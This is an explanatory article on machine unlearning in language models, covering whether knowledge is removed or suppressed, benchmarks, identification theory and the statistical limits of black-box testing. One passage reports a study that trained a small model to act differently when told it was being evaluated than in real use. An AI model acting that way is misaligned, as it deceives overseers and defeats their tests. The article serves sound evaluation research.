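# Whether a model's knowledge was removed or only suppressed, and which tests can tell

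## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), engineers and policymakers have looked to it since around 2016 as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten" without discarding a whole model each time one person asks for deletion. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, people also want to remove copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The most direct method is to train a new model without the unwanted material, but this usually costs too much for the largest models, so developers alter the finished model instead. It is then hard to tell whether the model has lost the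 knowledge or only stopped showing it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, and tested it before and after on 1,273 four-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Its score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing would give 25%. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Zephyr-7B lost only one point and Yi-34B two. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the work, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, described an earlier version of the method and made the strong claim that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

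The score itself supports much less. It is slightly higher than guessing would produce, since on 1,273 questions chance alone would rarely move the result more than two or three points from 25%. A model could reach 31% by answering about 8% of the questions from knowledge and guessing the rest, or by having no knowledge but sometimes ruling out a badly written option. More importantly, a low score has several possible causes. The knowledge may be gone, it may be intact but blocked from use in the answer, or the model may break down whenever the subject comes up. There is some sign of breakdown here, since Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, although nobody wanted to remove that knowledge.

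Li and colleagues were more cautious than the announcement, writing that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it alters only three of the model's layers. They also applied the same unlearning to a related model, Mistral-7B, then trained it further on the cybersecurity texts it was meant to forget. Its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. This suggests that the knowledge may have still been in the model, though training on such texts can also teach the subject anew.

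### What unlearning changes

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. They hold whatever the model has learned. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer, called activations, are different for every input. It then assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one. In the test above, Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable. Finetuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text, which changes the weights.

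Each fact in a model is spread over many weights, and each weight serves many facts. As Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can therefore find and cut out one item cleanly, the way an engineer can delete a database entry. Unlearning methods instead use a forget set, which is the material the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, which is material on which its behaviour should stay the same. Without a retain set, the easiest way to make a model lose one subject would be to make it lose all its knowledge. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the benchmark's questions as the forget set and text from Wikipedia as the retain set.

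Three methods come up again and again in this literature.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next word more probable. **Gradient ascent** does the reverse, adjusting them to make the forget set's words less probable. The method has no built-in stopping point, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the model soon produces gibberish in response to any prompt.

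**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. It minimises the average, over the forget set, of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the probability that the original model gave to the forget-set answer, p_new is the probability the altered model gives it now, and β is a setting above zero. Once p_new is far below p_old the expression is nearly flat, so examples the model has already lost stop pushing on the weights. As β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent.

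**Representation misdirection (RMU)**, the method in the Zephyr case, trains the model so that forget-set text produces large activations in a randomly chosen direction at one layer. Later layers cannot use these activations. A second term in the training objective keeps activations on retain-set text close to their original values.

Unlearning benchmarks differ as much as the methods do. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. They left out the most dangerous facts and asked about information that leads to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers a model's score on these questions without changing its scores on other tests.

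*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with no dangerous content, made up of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers finetune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, the model could only have learned about them from the finetuning text, and training a comparison model without the ones to be forgotten takes little compute. For each question, *TOFU* computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right one. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios look like those of the comparison model. WMDP has no comparison model, so a low score there counts in the method's favour whatever caused it.

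### Three meanings of "removed"

People who ask for knowledge to be removed may want any of three things.

People who want knowledge removed from a model may want *non-disclosure*, meaning that the model no longer puts the information in its answers. Non-disclosure is always relative to a set of questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a case study in which the verdict on a single unlearning method changed with the language of the question.

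They may want *irrecoverability*, meaning that nobody who holds the weights can recover the information within a stated effort, such as a given amount of computing or number of finetuning examples. The effort has to be stated because, with enough of it, anyone can teach almost any model almost anything. The most the standard can require is that recovering the knowledge takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. If recovery takes that much effort, the weights no longer hold the knowledge, and the result is called erasure. If the model doesn't produce the knowledge but some intervention brings it back with less effort, the result is called suppression.

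Removing knowledge may also mean *retraining equivalence*, where the model is as it would have been had it never trained on the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think the word "unlearning" should be used only for this. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions of models instead of single models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the training data D without the forget set F. It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. Researchers may measure that distance on the weights or on behaviour, which can give different results, but the comparison is always with retrained models.

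A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a woman's phone number appears on a web page in a model's training data, and she asks for its removal. One developer finetunes the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about her. This may well achieve non-disclosure, but the number can still be in the weights, where a little more finetuning would bring it out. Another developer retrains from scratch without the page, but an old directory elsewhere in the data lists the same number. This second model meets retraining equivalence and still prints the number when someone asks. Yoon and colleagues accept that consequence, since their definition covers the influence of particular data and not the model's answers. Bogen and colleagues add that even with every copy gone, a model may arrive at a particular phone number from what it has learned about other numbers.

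A model can also satisfy irrecoverability without satisfying retraining equivalence. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse every original problem and still be better at mathematics than it would have been without the solutions. That improvement would remain even if no amount of effort could recover any of the solutions, so the model would still differ from one that had never seen them.

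A correct answer after unlearning is also ambiguous because the model may have worked it out afresh. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes an attempt to make three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and then test whether they could solve problems that call for them. Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, and none recovered the other 9. The paper notes that the unlearning may have been incomplete, so some of those successes could come from memory rather than invention. But given a fairly detailed hint, unlearned versions of one model solved a problem on inverting a text-compression transform 37.5% of the time, against 0.8% for the original. Knowledge that survived from the original cannot fully explain that gap.

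### Hiding a fact among false ones

Some unlearning methods leave the true fact in the model and surround it with false ones. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) calls this obfuscation and argues that it adds knowledge instead of removing it. The paper defines real unlearning as a version of retraining equivalence, in which the model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation moves probability from the true answer to a few decoys, so a question that rules out the decoys may bring the true answer back.

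They tested this on ten real but fairly obscure people, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The obfuscation method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. It seemed to work on ordinary open questions. When asked where the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born, the model answered New York City. But on yes-or-no questions, the model agreed with every statement about the target, true or false. On five-choice questions, where guessing gives 20%, it still averaged 36.7% correct, compared with 74.3% before the obfuscation. Scores also varied a good deal, and for one pair of people the obfuscated model scored 72%, above the original model's 49%.

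Sun and colleagues also propose their own method, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the choices in automatically written questions about the target. The model scored 18.9% on the five-choice test, with almost perfectly even probabilities, and declined to answer 92.7% of the open questions. They conclude that the method removes the knowledge. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence for this, because the method trains the model to give even probabilities on such questions. The yes-or-no test is more independent of the training. When forced to choose, the model said yes to 78% of true answers and to between 58% and 75% of false ones, depending on which false answers Sun and colleagues used. A yes from this model therefore carries little information, but 23 questions with a true answer are too few to show that it carries none. All three tests only ask the model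 questions, without finetuning it to see whether the facts return, and there is no comparison with a model that never had them. Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, and suggest that with enough decoys obfuscation would become unlearning.

### What an evaluator can get at

How thoroughly someone can check a claim of removal depends on the access the developer gives them. For example, finetuning may reveal large differences between two models that seem identical when a person can only ask them questions.

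| What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can do | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send inputs and read the answers | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated each possible next word, including words it did not produce | Black-box or grey-box |
| Finetuning through an interface | Also train the model on chosen data through the developer's service, without holding the weights | Grey-box |
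| Full weights | Read and change every weight and activation | White-box |
| Training records | Inspect the training data, code and documentation | Outside-the-box |

The names for access levels are less settled than the table suggests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which introduced the term "outside-the-box", lists finetuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts it under grey-box access, together with output probabilities. "Black-box access" is often used more loosely to mean access to only inputs and outputs, sometimes including probabilities. It is safer to check what an evaluator could do than to rely on the name given to the access.

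*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access to a model is cumulative, meaning that whoever has the weights can do everything that people with less access can do. Training records, however, do not come with the weights. Someone who downloads an open model may not know what it was trained on, while a regulator could in principle hold the records without having access to the model. This matters for unlearning because retraining equivalence is a claim about training data. In practice, outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

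### Where the field draws the line

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, sorts the outcomes of unlearning into three levels. In *behavioural suppression*, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting, but the knowledge may remain in the weights. In *representation-level attenuation*, the trace inside the model is weaker but still present, and may be partly recoverable. In *true forgetting*, the model is equivalent, in both its behaviour and its internals, to one trained from scratch without the forget set.

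The survey pairs each level with an attacker. Behavioural suppression protects against someone who only types ordinary questions. Attenuation makes the knowledge harder to recover for an attacker who knows how the developer built the model and can retrain it on a little related data. Only true forgetting protects against someone with the full weights. Shankar and colleagues therefore conclude that suppression is enough to stop a model reciting copyrighted text, but that personal data calls for attenuation and hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. They find that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

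This scale is useful as a rough measure of ambition, but its top level combines equivalence to retraining with protection against attackers, which the phone number example separates. A model retrained without the web page meets the survey's definition of true forgetting, yet it offers no protection against an attacker if the number was also in the directory. Retraining equivalence is also harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because it needs an exact list of the data to leave out, and nobody has listed all the textbooks, papers and forum posts that cover a subject like virology. The research papers in Li and colleagues' forget set only approximate the subject. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability rather than of unlearning in their sense. Until someone specifies the data that Zephyr-7B should never have seen, there is no retrained model to compare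 it with, and the remaining question is how much effort it would take to recover the biology knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify individual methods. *SoK* (2025), a review that sorts methods by what their designers intended, treats gradient ascent as the typical way to attempt removal. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, and RMU as obfuscation. Sun and colleagues classify NPO as obfuscation. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about fact, because the labels imply different things about what remains in the weights after the method has run.

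## When can a fact about a model be identified from its outputs?

Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent removes knowledge from a model's weights or only suppresses its output. Testing the model's outputs may not settle this, because some facts about a model would remain uncertain even if an evaluator had seen every output it could ever give. Economists and statisticians call this a problem of identification.

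In its basic sense, a quantity is identified if researchers who knew the whole population their data came from would then know that quantity. Lewbel (2018) explains the idea this way in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses in economics. Estimation is a separate problem, which arises because researchers only ever have a sample. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew the distinction in 1949 by imagining unlimited observations of a given kind and asking what would still be unknown.

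In a simplified version of one of Lewbel's examples, an instrument measures the square of an unknown number, plus some random noise, and the readings average 9. More readings would give a more precise estimate of the square, but they could not show whether the number is 3 or −3. Learning the sign from another source would settle it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, states the general rule that more data cannot fix a failure of identification, and only better data can help.

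The Zephyr model scored 31% on biology questions. Asking more questions of the same sort would shrink the margin of error around that score. But if missing knowledge and blocked knowledge would both produce 31%, we couldn't tell which was the cause even from an exact score.

Data can confine a quantity to a range without fixing its exact value. Economists call this partial identification, and Manski's basic case is a survey with missing answers. Suppose pollsters reach 80% of the people they want to ask, and half of those reached support a proposal. These supporters make up 40% of the whole group. The 20% who were not reached might all support the proposal or all oppose it, so total support lies between 40% and 60%. The width of the range equals the missing share, so a bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

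An unlearned model that declines to answer creates the same kind of gap. The model that Sun and colleagues trained to be evenly uncertain declined 92.7% of open questions about its targets. Without an assumption about those questions, the share of answers the model still held could lie anywhere in a range at least 92.7 percentage points wide. An evaluator could get a single figure by assuming that the declined questions are like the answered ones. Manski thinks researchers make this assumption far too readily. It is hard to defend here because nobody knows why the model answered some questions and declined others.

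### A criterion for identification

An evaluator has to define three things before asking whether an evaluation can establish a fact about a model. The *class of models* is every model that could be the one under test, given what the evaluator knows. The *observation scheme* is what the evaluator gets to see, such as the answers to 1,273 questions or the answer to every possible input. The *estimand* is the fact in question, such as whether the weights hold a certain phone number.

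Two models are observationally equivalent if the scheme gives the same observations for both. For models that answer partly at random, this means that each answer has the same probability under both models. An estimand is point identified if some rule computes its correct value from the observations for every model in the class.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, prove a simple criterion for when such a rule exists. Write O(h) for the observations that model h produces and τ(h) for the value of the estimand. Then τ is point identified if and only if

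O(h) = O(h′) implies τ(h) = τ(h′), for every pair of models h and h′ in the class.

In other words, no two observationally equivalent models may differ on the estimand.

To prove this, first suppose that two equivalent models differ in the estimand, so that one holds the phone number and the other does not. Any rule gets the same observations from both models and must return the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Now suppose that no equivalent models differ in the estimand. If we group the models in the class by the observations they give, the estimand has only one value within each group, so a rule that finds the matching group and returns its value is always right.

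Luo and colleagues state this for a finite class of deterministic models, where a computer can check every pair of models. The statement doesn't depend on how many answers an evaluator has. Having too few is an additional problem that more answers would solve.

The criterion applies to each estimand separately, so an evaluator may be able to identify one fact about a model but not others. Non-disclosure is a fact about outputs, so complete outputs are enough to establish it. Irrecoverability depends on what someone could do with the weights, and models with the same outputs can have different weights, so outputs alone may not establish it. Retraining equivalence depends on the training data, which even the weights may not determine.

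### Three models with the same answers

Imagine three small programs that give people's four-digit office extensions. Each has a stored table, which plays the part of a language model's weights.

Model A's table has entries for Ann and Ben. It answers "unknown" to any other input.

Model B's table has the same two entries and a third for Cleo, whose extension is 7351. Before B answers, a gate checks the input and returns "unknown" for any request for Cleo's extension. No password or special wording bypasses the gate.

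Model C also has the gate, but its entry for Cleo is scrambled. The developer chose four random digits, 5806, as a key and added each to the matching digit of 7351, dropping any tens. The developer then stored the result, 2157, in the table. The key is on paper in the developer's safe.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entry for Cleo | none | 7351 | 2157 |
| Answer for Ann | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |
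| Answer for Ben | 2093 | 2093 | 2093 |
| Answer for Cleo | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Answer for Cleo with any gate disabled | unknown | 7351 | 2157 |

The three models give the same answer to every possible input, so even a complete list of inputs and outputs would not show an evaluator which model was present. Since A and B are equivalent under this scheme but differ on whether the table contains 7351, the criterion implies that no method can determine that fact from the answers.

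White-box access changes what the evaluator can observe. If the evaluator can disable the gate and ask for Cleo again, B returns 7351 and A still returns "unknown". Searching the stored tables for 7351 would also tell A and B apart.

Both tests can fail on C. With its gate disabled, C returns 2157, which an evaluator who knows the real extension will mark as wrong, and a search for 7351 finds nothing. The evaluator may notice that C has an entry where A has none, but cannot tell whether it means anything. Four random digits could also happen to be 2157, and a model with that meaningless entry would match C under every test of the program. A neural network lacks even the clue of an extra entry, because every weight holds some number.

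Whether C knows Cleo's extension depends on what the person trying to recover it has. For each of the 10,000 possible extensions, exactly one key would have produced 2157, so someone with the table but no key has to guess among 10,000 numbers, just like someone holding A. The extension is erased for that person but only suppressed for the developer, who can open the safe and subtract.

The length of the key matters as well. Suppose C stored a whole textbook, scrambled with the same four digits repeated. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 keys, and almost certainly only one would turn the entry into readable text. The table itself would then hold the textbook, and keeping the key in a safe would protect very little.

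*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different definition, under which a capability is erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed, even if light finetuning could restore some of it. By this definition, B's entry for Cleo is erased, although it is stored in the table in plain digits. The definition is convenient because it refers only to inputs and outputs, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish A from B. It covers what a user can get out of a model, but a person who downloads the weights can also inspect and finetune them.

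### From toy models to real evaluations

The criterion can show that a test is bad before anyone runs it. Luo and colleagues did this for tests of logical reasoning, in which a model reads facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. Because a model can reach the right answer by reasoning or by a shortcut, they wanted to know whether it changes its answer correctly when an edit to the puzzle changes the right answer, and keeps its answer when an edit doesn't. Both had to hold however the answer options were labelled and however the tester determined which one the model chose.

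Seven simple patterns of behaviour, written out by hand, all gave the same answers on the original puzzles. One was ideal and six were flawed, including one that never changed its answer and one that changed it after any edit. Adding edits that change the right answer left three flawed patterns that still looked ideal. Adding harmless edits left two, adding a second way of reading the model's choice left one, and using all six ways of labelling the options left none.

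The full design made 36 kinds of observation, but two were enough. To find them, Luo and colleagues listed the observations on which each flawed pattern differed from the ideal one, then searched for the smallest set containing at least one observation from every list. This analysis needed no language model. They also showed that the distinction matters in practice by testing two small open models, which answered 62.0% of the original puzzles correctly but responded properly to the edits only 32.4% of the time.

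Models A and B answer every question the same way, so no set of questions can tell them apart. Disabling the gate and then asking for Cleo does distinguish them, because their answers differ. However, this result depends on which models the evaluator considered. An evaluator who had thought of A and B but not C would wrongly conclude that the gate test is sufficient. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work, where an eighth pattern might require more observations.

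Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies identification to alignment, meaning roughly that a model follows the intended rules everywhere and not just when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro calls two accounts of a model's alignment normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same observations under an evaluation. The main theorem assumes that the evaluation covers only finitely many interactions, that models can respond to signs that they are being evaluated, and that the class of models considered contains two that behave alike throughout the evaluation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can determine which of the two models is present.

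The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption. Once the class contains two such models, the conclusion follows immediately, even if neither can recognise a test. The ability to recognise tests helps explain why such a pair might exist. The theorem also concerns a weaker equivalence than the one between A, B and C, because Santos-Grueiro's two models differ on some input that the evaluation left out. In principle, a further question could reveal the difference.

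Santos-Grueiro shows that a language model can behave in this way by finetuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in real use. On new prompts with the same wording in the instructions, it gave the correct label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it gave the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them. The behavior depended on the exact wording, so a slightly different test would have revealed that something was odd.

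Santos-Grueiro also takes the experiment as evidence that training does not naturally avoid such conditional behaviour, but this goes too far because the training examples explicitly taught the switch. The experiment shows that a developer can easily build such a model, not how often one arises by accident. That possibility alone matters for unlearning, because an unlearning method does train a model to behave differently on one subject. A model with something like B's gate is therefore a likely outcome and belongs in the class.

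### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

Suppose a model correctly answers 7351 when someone asks for Cleo's four-digit extension. A model without that information would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing it. If the model also gives a second person's extension correctly, the chance of two lucky guesses is one in 100 million. For practical purposes, the answers prove that the model has the information.

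The proof depends on the answer being hard to guess. A model that guesses will get one four-choice question right a quarter of the time, but ten in a row only about once in a million attempts. The evaluator also has to count every attempt, since a model that produces random extensions will hit the right one about once in 10,000 tries. A right answer proves that the model can produce the information, but not that it remembered it, as the rediscovered algorithms showed.

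Wrong answers don't help an evaluator distinguish model A from model B, because both always answer "unknown" for Cleo. A thousand "unknowns" are equally likely from either model, so an evaluator who began unsure which was present remains just as unsure. If the questions vary, they can rule out models with leaky gates that some wording would have opened, but they never rule out B.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a general theory around this asymmetry. It treats the evaluator and the model under test as systems that sort inputs into groups and cannot tell apart inputs in the same group. A system's reply can therefore depend only on the input's group. It follows that if a model draws every distinction the evaluator draws, it can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable reply. A model must fail on at least one of two inputs if it cannot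 tell them apart and they share no acceptable reply.

Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions by looking only at the final digit. There are twenty possible solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and an answer from 0 to 9. A model passes the test if it sends back a solution that the judge cannot tell from the original. A model that reads the reasoning and one that reads only the final digit can send back the same twenty replies, so the judge cannot find out that the first can distinguish more solutions. A model that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3, and the judge can tell those apart, so it gets one of them wrong. Passing therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least the solutions that the judge can, but not whether it can distinguish more.

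This part of the theory gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for knowledge. If two questions have different answers, a model must distinguish them to answer both correctly. But a model may distinguish every virology question from every other without having the knowledge to answer any of them. Mahran points out that a program that merely copies its input passes the test perfectly.

Another of Mahran's results bears more directly on unlearning. If one model draws at least every distinction that a weaker model draws, some way of choosing its replies makes its behaviour identical to the weaker model's. No evaluator who sees only behaviour can then tell them apart. Model B copies A in this way. The theorem doesn't show that a real network could compute such a copy or that training would find it. It also assumes that replies depend only on the current input, not on earlier questions.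 It doesn't cover tests that finetune the model or add noise to its weights, because those tests examine a changed model.

The theory also gives a reason not to treat failure as a sign of concealment. Mahran considers a detector that flags any model that fails the evaluator's test of telling inputs apart. If the evaluator tries every input, the detector flags every model that really can't make one of the evaluator's distinctions, but never flags a model that conceals extra ability by behaving exactly like one with the same ability as the evaluator.

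### Assumptions that restore identification

An evaluator who cannot make new kinds of observation can still make progress by adding an assumption that rules out some of the models. In the toy example, suppose that any model holding an extension gives it when asked. This rules out B and C, so an answer of "unknown" proves that the extension is absent. Mahran calls a similar condition "cooperation" and argues that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume this condition.

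It is reasonable to assume that some models cooperate, meaning that they answer when they can. If nobody has trained a model to withhold anything and it has no other reason to do so, repeated failure to give Cleo's extension is decent evidence that it doesn't have it. The assumption is much weaker after unlearning, because a developer has just trained the model to stop giving certain answers. Assuming that the model would still answer if it could means assuming that the unlearning didn't work by suppression, and whether it did is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

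A limit on storage would also let an evaluator identify the fact from outputs. If the evaluator knows that each program has room for only two entries, correct answers for Ann and Ben show that Cleo's entry is not stored. Santos-Grueiro similarly allows that a severely restricted class, such as models that cannot represent context, might make alignment identifiable. Nobody has a limit that tight for a language model with billions of weights, and it would be very hard to show that such a model had no room left for one phone number.

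Weaker assumptions may narrow a range without reducing it to a single value. Manski describes three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put a survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If patients of all three have the same survival rate, it must lie between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could try this with an unlearned model by testing it in several languages and assuming that its weights hold the same facts whichever language the question is in. If the model gives 40% of the answers in English and 55% in Spanish, it holds at least 55% of the facts. Combining the tests raises the minimum but leaves the maximum at 100%, because wrong answers and refusals never show that a fact is missing.

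Economists have long used assumptions to learn things they could not learn from data alone. In one of Lewbel's examples, changes in people's income shift the demand for a product, so economists can learn from the resulting prices and sales how supply responds to price. Nothing comparable shifts supply, so they cannot learn how demand responds. If they assume that the supply curve is bent in a particular way instead of straight, both responses can become identifiable from the same kinds of data. The extra knowledge comes from that assumption, and Lewbel advises using outside evidence instead where it is available. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

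Manski knows of no serious ground for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more often true. On that view, an evaluator has no reason to prefer model A to B just because A has a shorter table and no gate. In this case, simplicity may even favour B. An unlearned model starts out with the knowledge in its weights, and adding a gate can be a small change, while removing everything that encodes a subject may take a large one. A change to three layers, like the one Li and colleagues made, is easier to imagine as a gate than as a thorough deletion.

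## Would asking more questions be enough?

No number of questions can distinguish model A from model B, because B's gate never fails. Other gates may fail on some inputs. For example, a model D might store Cleo's extension behind a gate that recognises requests in English but not in Welsh. A complete list of inputs and answers would distinguish D from A, since D answers 7351 to a Welsh request and A never does. But an evaluator with a limited number of questions may never ask in Welsh.

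Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong such an evaluator can be. The theory covers any behaviour that a model shows only on certain inputs, called triggers. For hidden knowledge, a trigger is any prompt that makes the model reveal something its developer tried to remove. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) mentions that different phrasings, cues in the surrounding text and multi-turn conversations can draw out the same knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions using the hidden fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning can also reveal it.

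### Drawing questions at random

Suppose an evaluator draws m questions at random from a test pool. Triggers make up a share ε of the pool and a larger share δ of the inputs the model receives in real use. The shares can differ without anyone intending it, for example when the triggers are inputs in Welsh. If one test question in 1,000 is in Welsh and the model is used in an office where a fifth of requests are, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.2.

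Srivastava gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is worst. L is the average loss on triggers minus the average loss on other inputs. If revealing Cleo's extension counts as 1 and anything else as 0, L is 1 for model D. The evaluator wants to estimate deployment risk, which is the average loss in real use.

The proof compares a safe model, such as A, with an unsafe one, such as D, that gives the same answers to everything except triggers. A random question misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so m questions all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, the evaluator has seen the same answers from either model and must give the same estimate for both. But their real risks differ by at least δL, so the errors for the two models must add up to at least δL. It follows that, for at least one of the two models, any method of estimation has an average error of at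 least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The simple argument above would give δL/2 instead of δL/4. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two because it considers only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks.

In the Welsh example, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.045 after 100 questions, 0.018 after 1,000 and 0.0025 after 3,000. The real difference in risk is 0.2, so 100 questions are too few, but 3,000 help a lot. If the pool contains no Welsh, however, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at 0.05 however many questions the evaluator asks, so the evaluator needs a different pool.

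### How long a rare leak can stay hidden

With ε at 0.001, an evaluator needs 1,000 questions on average to reach the first trigger, but there is a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 questions. Srivastava gives 2,996 as the number required for a 95% chance of at least one trigger. This is more than necessary, because the proof replaces (1 − ε)^m with the slightly larger e^(−mε). The exact minimum is 2,995, which Kaur (2026) gives for the same calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

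| Share of test questions that are triggers | Average number of questions to the first hit | Questions for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 1,000 questions all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 299,572 | 99% |

These figures assume that the model reveals the information every time a prompt contains a trigger, but language models often answer partly at random. If a model gives the hidden answer to the right prompt only one time in ten, an evaluator who asks each question once needs about ten times as many questions.

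The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the trigger rate when n random questions produce no hits. A rate of p would give that result with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The evaluator can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. Kaur calculates that no hits on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would put the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

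If a model gives 3,000 answers without disclosing a fact, the rate of disclosure is probably no higher than one in 1,000. That may be good enough for an embarrassing but harmless fact. But a service that receives a million such questions a day could still disclose a dangerous fact 1,000 times a day. People also share prompts that work, so a trigger that was very rare during testing can become common within days of somebody finding it.

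The rule also assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often contain many variants of one template, and a model that refuses the first variant will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 variants and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand such questions give about as much information as 290 independent ones, so a clean result rules out rates above roughly 1% rather than 0.3%.

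### Whose questions are they?

A clean result puts an upper limit on the trigger rate only for questions like those in the test. Kaur proves this with a simple case in which all the harmful behaviour occurs on questions that the test almost never includes but real users almost always ask. Three thousand clean answers in English put no limit on model D's trigger rate in Welsh. To extend the result to real use, the evaluator has to assume something about how the test questions relate to the ones people will ask.

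Some evidence suggests that this assumption is unsafe. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. But these users were mostly doing ordinary things, and Kaur points out that the benchmarks may still resemble the prompts of real attackers, which are the ones that matter for hidden hazardous knowledge.

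Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates they predicted were usually within a small factor of the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between their test software and the real product, not to the choice of conversations.

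Tests that use real conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. Past conversations may also contain few attempts to recover knowledge from an unlearned model, because people had no reason to try while the older model simply answered.

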